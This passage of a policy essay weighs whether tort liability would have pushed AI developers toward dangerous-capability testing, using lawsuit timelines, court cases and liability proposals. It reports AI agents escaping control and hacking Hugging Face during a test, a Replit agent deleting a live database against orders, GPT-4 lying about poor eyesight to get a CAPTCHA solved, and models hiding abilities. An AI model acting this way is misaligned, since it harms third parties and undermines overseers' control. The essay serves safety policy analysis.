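These changes would speed up claims, but he doesn't think they would be enough. Like Wagner, he thinks liability discourages companies from looking for harm, which matters more for AI because the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do. Liability can also make a company close to bankruptcy more reckless. Suppose a developer with $10 billion expects to lose a $12 billion judgment. Rushing out a new model with a 30% chance of earning $20 billion might save it. If the model causes another disaster instead, the owners lose nothing more, because the company was going bankrupt anyway.

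In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent oversight. One of his interim proposals would directly encourage testing by making developers pay extra damages if they cause harm and had not employed independent evaluators.

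### Why tort law might play only a supporting role

Van der Merwe and his coauthors, including Ramakrishnan, had already given tort law a subsidiary role in 2024. They see real advantages in it, because courts can judge a new danger without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and an industry would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one agency. But if they had to pick one, they would probably pick regulation.

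Several of their reasons are general ones that Shavell gave, such as victims who cannot trace the harm and companies that cannot pay for it. Two others concern speed more directly. Most claims settle, and a settlement sets no precedent, so the law develops slowly even when many people sue. Claims that reach judgment can take years or even decades. Developers that underestimate their own risks are also the most likely to release models quickly and, like Massengill with its elixir, the least likely to worry about damages.

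Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, is more optimistic about liability, provided it is strict. People disagree so much about the dangers of AI that legislators may never agree on a rule, while a court only has to deal with harm that has already happened. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. He expects negligence liability to be less effective, because courts will ask whether the developer followed established safety practices rather than whether it should have built such a model at all.

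Existing testing practice makes liability look quicker than it would have been on its own. Courts treat a company's failure to follow industry custom as strong evidence of carelessness, and in 2026 a plaintiff can point to the evaluations that other developers run. Without the voluntary commitments and government institutes, that custom might not have developed, and the first plaintiffs would have had to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have invented the tests.

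### Estimating the lag

A lawsuit has to pass through several stages before it changes what an industry does. First, the developer usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then rules on the pleadings, deciding whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if everything she alleged were true. This is when courts first decide questions such as whether a model is a product. A settlement or a verdict follows, and then other developers have to adopt the test.

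The best evidence on timing comes from lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose son had died in February 2024 sued over his death that October. The judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and a settlement was reported in January 2026.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to suit | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 8 months in *Garcia*; 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
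| Suit to ruling on the pleadings | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months | 7 months in *Garcia* |
| Ruling to settlement or verdict | 8 months | 24 months | 48 months | 8 months in *Garcia*; the Pinto verdict came almost six years after the crash |
| Outcome to industry practice | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months | No AI case yet; about ten years for the insurers' offset crash test |
| Total | 29 months | 57 months | 114 months | |

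The figures in the three middle columns are judgments based on a few cases. The length of the last stage is the least certain. It could be short because only a handful of companies build frontier models and each can run a new test on a computer. But someone would first have to develop a reliable test, and the automatic-protection rule for cars shows how long an industry can argue about whether a test is reliable.

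If the attack on Hugging Face counts as the first serious harm of the relevant kind, these totals imply that testing would become routine at the end of 2028 at the earliest, in 2031 on the middle estimate and in 2036 on the slow one. Those dates are roughly six, eight and thirteen years after the release of ChatGPT. The middle estimate of eight years is about twice the shortest average wait consistent with the historical record since 1963, and far less than the 64 years on the long clock.

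All three estimates assume that the claim succeeds at every stage. If each of the four stages has a 70% chance of success, a claim from a single incident has only a 24% chance of passing them all. With five incidents, the chance that at least one claim passes would rise to about 75% if the claims were independent. They would not really be independent, since an early ruling that developers owe no duty to victims of misuse could defeat the later claims too.

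Companies may also react before a case ends. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was 20 months after the death that led to the *Garcia* suit, a year after the suit was filed, and more than two months before news of the settlement. The suit probably contributed, but federal regulators were also investigating companion chatbots, and California had just passed its law on them. Removing this feature also didn't require the company to test anything.

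### The summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face allows a direct comparison between the speed of lawsuits and that of other pressures. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to July 11–13. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only after Hugging Face reported the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

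| Date | What happened | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | Press reports that Hugging Face wants full traces and $100 million of computing power | 2 weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | 5 weeks |
| September 28 | Florida's attorney general asks a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models | 11 weeks |
| September 29 | A public interest group sues for an injunction | 11 weeks |
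| November 16 | California sues for an injunction and civil penalties | 18 weeks |

Axios reported the August announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered the reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good results) that prepares models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

By then, nobody had brought a damages claim over the attack for a court to decide. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that cites Politico, calls the September 29 suit the first court action over the incident. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida had asked for its order a day earlier, but over a much wider range of complaints, including how ChatGPT treats children.

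Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued on September 29, had not been hacked. It said it had a right to sue because it had diverted staff and money to deal with the incident (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not allow private plaintiffs to collect damages. LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing such access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no basis.

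California's complaint also would not compensate the victim. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but according to its title, the complaint seeks civil penalties, which do not go to the victim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Hugging Face was in a very strong position to sue. It knew that OpenAI was behind the attack, it had detailed logs, and OpenAI was rich. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue for damages, although Hugging Face would have had to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, and that cooperation mattered more, according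 to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). The liability process therefore ended with the decision not to sue, before any of the difficult questions about AI law came up.

### Whether fear of liability played a part

Liability may have had an influence even without a claim. OpenAI's lawyers knew in July that Hugging Face might sue, that AB 316 had removed one obvious defense, and that a second attack after such a clear warning would be much harder to excuse. Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power looks much like a settlement demand, although OpenAI had agreed to nothing when Constantin (2026) reported it in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Ramakrishnan thinks that much of the industry takes some risks seriously "perhaps partly" because it is exposed to tort liability.

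The legal risk was also plausible. Two years before the attack, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical developer whose model, during a test, creates a computer worm that escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could be liable under existing law for failing to contain the worm.

But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had lost control of its systems, the press was following the story, and customers and governments wanted to know whether it could happen again. Any of these could explain a two-week pause. Other developers moved quickly without being sued over the attack. Anthropic, for example, had reviewed its own tests and published the results by early August. AI developers seem to learn from each other's accidents much faster than Whitford's lawnmower makers learned from each other's lawsuits, perhaps because AI accidents now make international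 news.

The later lawsuits may produce information that the early response did not. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had made public. But the state complains that its subpoenas produced little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and a private plaintiff would probably have had even more trouble getting information.

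The attack is an awkward precedent for using liability to encourage testing, because it happened during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that would have masked their ability. California and LASST both treat the missing safeguards and the poor supervision as part of what OpenAI did wrong. A developer that fears similar suits could respond by securing its tests better or by running fewer of them.

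## Which AI dangers would liability-driven testing have covered?

Lawsuits would have led AI developers to test mostly for harm to their own users and for attacks on other people's computers, and very little for biological weapons or a large-scale loss of control over a model. Actual testing followed nearly the opposite pattern, with outside experts already testing models for the last two dangers by early 2023, before the first American injury suit over a chatbot's output.

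A developer that cares only about its legal liability will test for a danger if the person harmed can sue, that person can prove the developer's model was responsible, and the developer can pay the damages. Past cases also help by showing the developer what to test for.

| Danger | Who could sue | Proof against one developer | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a vulnerable user | The user or the family | Good, because a transcript exists | Yes |
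| Defamation | The person defamed | Good on what the model wrote, poor on the damage | Yes |
| A faulty agent's damage to a client | The client | Good, but the contract limits the claim | Yes |
| An attack on a third party's network | The network's owner | Good if the agent left traces, poor if a criminal hid them | Usually |
| Help with a biological weapon | Survivors and families | Poor | Not after a large attack |
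| Loss of control | Victims of a small escape, perhaps nobody after a large one | Good for a small escape | Not after a large one |

### Harm to users and clients

Families of vulnerable users have already sued, partly over testing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. It also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. Several later suits repeat these allegations, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

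Two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. This is probably the clearest example so far of a new AI test following a lawsuit, though federal regulators had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September. OpenAI estimated at the time that more than a million people a week had ChatGPT conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. When a danger is this common, a developer has plenty of realistic cases to test against. Families who sue still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

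Defamation also has an obvious plaintiff and a written record, but the damage is often small. In 2023 a journalist received a response from ChatGPT that falsely described Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, but the journalist had neither believed nor published the claim, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A developer can test how often its model produces false accusations, but it cannot check the model's output about every person. Developers would have measured such errors even without lawsuits, because customers want accurate answers.

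A client whose AI agent does damage usually knows which company to blame. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database while he was trying it out, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced within days that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Replit had much more reason to fear losing customers than being sued, because software contracts typically cap what a client can recover and negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

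### Harm to strangers

Liability would add the most when an AI attacks a third party's network, because the victim is not a customer and cannot take its business elsewhere. Hugging Face could have made a strong claim after OpenAI's agents broke into its computers in July 2026. But Ramakrishnan explains that if an agent repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, ordinary tort law does not compensate the owner for investigating, however much that costs. The owner would need another law, such as a computer crime statute.

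Proof becomes much harder when a criminal uses the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of users' requests. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy without leaving such a record. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though this is riskier. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court could treat publishing the weights without good reason as careless.

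Liability would probably have given developers more reason to test whether an agent attacks outside computers on its own than to test how much it helps a criminal, because in the first case the developer has nobody else to blame.

No known biological attack has been carried out with decisive help from AI, so developers have no cases to learn from. Even after an attack, investigators might not find the attacker, let alone the model he had used. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, and he had died before it did so. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the same information in a library.

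Some harms would also be too large for a developer to pay for. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor who wants to use liability to reduce catastrophic AI risk, said that insurance policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, that covers 1,000 deaths. A developer that could pay no more than its insurance would lose the same amount whether an attack killed 1,000 people or 100,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms as well.

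Liability may do more to prevent small losses of control than large ones. The attack on Hugging Face was a small case with a known victim, and the fear of being sued over another gives a developer reason to secure its test environment. But if a model escaped and disabled a country's infrastructure, there might be no working court to sue in. Liability also gives developers little reason to test for problems that arise before an escape. A test of whether a model hides its abilities from its developer could be extremely valuable, but no one can sue over a model that has only become better at hiding them.

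Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. In the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil concedes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI interference in an election.

### How dangerous capability evaluations began

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing the model on March 14, 2023. More than 50 took part, examining subjects such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Those from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that relied on donations, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves, acquire money or computing power, and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on an online job site to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. The center's researchers concluded that the model could not survive and spread on its own.

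These tests were not systematic in the sense used here, since there was no settled protocol and no set consequence if the model did badly. Commitments and written policies followed:

| Date | Step | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise to have their models tested inside and outside the company before release | The companies, at the White House's request |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a policy that ties stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities | Anthropic |
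| November 2023 | Britain turns a task force set up that spring into the AI Safety Institute | The British government, which had given the task force £100 million |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind |

The first outside tests and the first company policy were about 13 months apart, a much shorter gap than any in the history of cars or drugs. This happened without a disaster, a verdict or a statute.

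### The search for a legal motive

The timing makes it unlikely that lawsuits prompted the first tests. Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, and the first widely reported suit over a chatbot user's death came in October 2024. The choice of tests also suggests that liability wasn't the motive. A lawyer trying to limit OpenAI's exposure in 2022 would have worried much more about copyright, privacy and defamation than about models copying themselves.

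The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave a different reason in May 2023, when they signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may also have tested voluntarily to influence the regulation they expected, much as carmakers offered voluntary standards in 1966.

Better evidence of legal thinking comes from 2024, when Anthropic wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. According to Weil, Anthropic asked them to focus on deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm occurs. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the harm. A good testing program would then also be legal protection, which Anthropic evidently understood. However, it had adopted its own testing policy ten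 months before the letter.

There is no public sign that liability was a main reason for testing in 2022, but a legal motive is still possible. Companies keep their lawyers' advice confidential, and a developer would be unlikely to announce that it was testing for fear of being sued.

### What the law now requires

European Union law requires developers to test the most capable AI models. The AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

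A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories are generally expected to involve independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

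California mainly requires disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe a particular test or require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar in approach, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq.

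Both state laws address dangers that liability covers poorly. Ramakrishnan notes that both define severe harm to include serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision. California's law lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft.

These duties can also strengthen private suits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. A plaintiff who can show that a developer skipped a legally required evaluation no longer has to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run it.

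### Weil's proposal

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Under his plan, as summarized in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), developers would face strict liability and have to buy liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, and courts would award punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

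Weil would use punitive damages, which normally punish outrageous conduct, to charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose an AI agent running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and, if the case showed that it had risked something far worse, for that risk as well.

In the interview with Filan, Weil imagines a system that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. The second has an expected cost of $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people alive today. If the developer could expect ten smaller cases to reach court, each would carry about $8.1 billion in punitive damages.

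The damages would be higher when preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Without this difference, a developer could save money by suppressing embarrassing minor failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

If courts applied the plan as he intends, developers would have a financial reason to run many more kinds of tests, including tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, even if no attack had ever happened.

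### Near misses and reluctant courts

The punitive damages depend on smaller accidents happening first. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, the damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Covering human extinction would require eight million near misses. AI help with a biological weapon may produce very few, since a failed plot often stays secret. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, a system of government approval like the one for drugs may be necessary.

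American courts might also refuse to award such sums. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a near miss did $20 million of damage, that would allow at most about $180 million, a small fraction of the $8.1 billion in the example. Weil can cite a 1993 decision that upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people who are not part of the case.

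Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities while opposing experts contradicted each other. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect across many cases. That is less reassuring for extreme risks, because one sincere expert could put the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in a hundred million, and the damages would differ a hundredfold.

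The proposal could also discourage developers from studying the risks of their systems, because an internal study that found a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be strong evidence for the plaintiff. Weil would base damages on what the developer knew or should have known, so a developer could not avoid them entirely by refusing to look, but it is harder to prove what a company should have discovered than what it wrote down.

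Some developers would respond to liability by withholding models. Weil wants this to happen when a model is too dangerous, and says that a developer with doubts should wait until better safety tools exist. But strict liability could also discourage the release of useful models. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that is good at hacking, which might help defenders more than attackers if it were published. A developer could also keep using a withheld model inside the company, where it could still escape and outsiders would see fewer near misses.

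### Strict liability, negligence and insurance

Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about which rule works better when a developer could not pay for a disaster. Ramakrishnan considers a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programs. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each program to the expected loss.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
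|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive program would be best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Negligence can do better because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer will spend $50 million on it to avoid a total of $60 million under the basic program. But if courts insist on the comprehensive program, the developer will choose the basic one, because the comprehensive one costs $200 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but his numbers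 support this only for the advanced one.

Compulsory insurance could close more of the gap without waiting for a near miss. Suppose the law required this developer to carry $10 billion of cover, and the premium equaled the insurer's expected payout. The advanced program would then be the cheapest, or the comprehensive program if the required cover were $40 billion. The insurer would insist on tests because it would have to know which program the developer was running and how well it worked.

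This part of Weil's plan is the most likely to produce testing before anyone gets hurt, but it relies on insurers offering cover several times larger than today's maximum. Weil would start with a low threshold for what counts as insurable and raise it for any developer that proves it can buy more. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers usually insist on a cap and may be unable to cover risks this uncertain.

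The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers one way around that by limiting a nuclear operator's liability for an accident to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues would use a similar cap to reward AI developers that adopt strict safety standards. Weil rejects a cap because it would protect developers from the losses he wants them to worry about.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to van der Merwe and colleagues that liability should be the main tool, not a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. This is defensible as a description of what his reformed system might do, but it does not describe the law that developers faced in 2022, which had none of the three parts he proposes.

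### Evaluations as evidence of reasonable care

Voluntary evaluations have strengthened lawsuits by giving courts something to compare a developer with. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, already have legal force for this reason.

The same evaluations also protect developers. OpenAI said in its answer to the Raine suit that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before release. The judge in the Walters case gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce false statements. Weil expects a developer that completes the standard evaluations to escape liability in most negligence cases, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

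Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can decide that releasing a dangerous model was careless in itself, however many tests the developer ran first. In every case he found, the AI developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which gives the plaintiff a reason to examine those precautions. No developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

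*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes formalizing this protection. Developers could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care, and in return they would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. That would give them a strong reason to get tested, but little legal reason to look for misuse that the certifier had not thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protections would freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

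Without voluntary evaluations, developers would have lost a defense, but plaintiffs would probably have lost more. Courts can find a whole industry negligent for omitting a precaution. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, the court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs did without one. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the cargo. But anyone could buy a radio in 1932, whereas a developer in 2023 would have had no ready-made test to buy without voluntary evaluations.

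Plaintiffs would also have had fewer experts to call. Independent experts are already scarce, and without voluntary testing, many of the outside organizations that evaluate models might not exist. Developers would also have published fewer of the warnings that now make misuse foreseeable.

The loss would have mattered least in lawsuits over chatbots, where a jury can read the transcript and judge for itself. It would have mattered much more after a cyberattack, because the victim would need an expert to explain what the developer could have tested and what the test would have found. So the middle estimate of about five years from the first serious harm to routine testing is probably too short for cyberattacks if nobody had already developed the tests.
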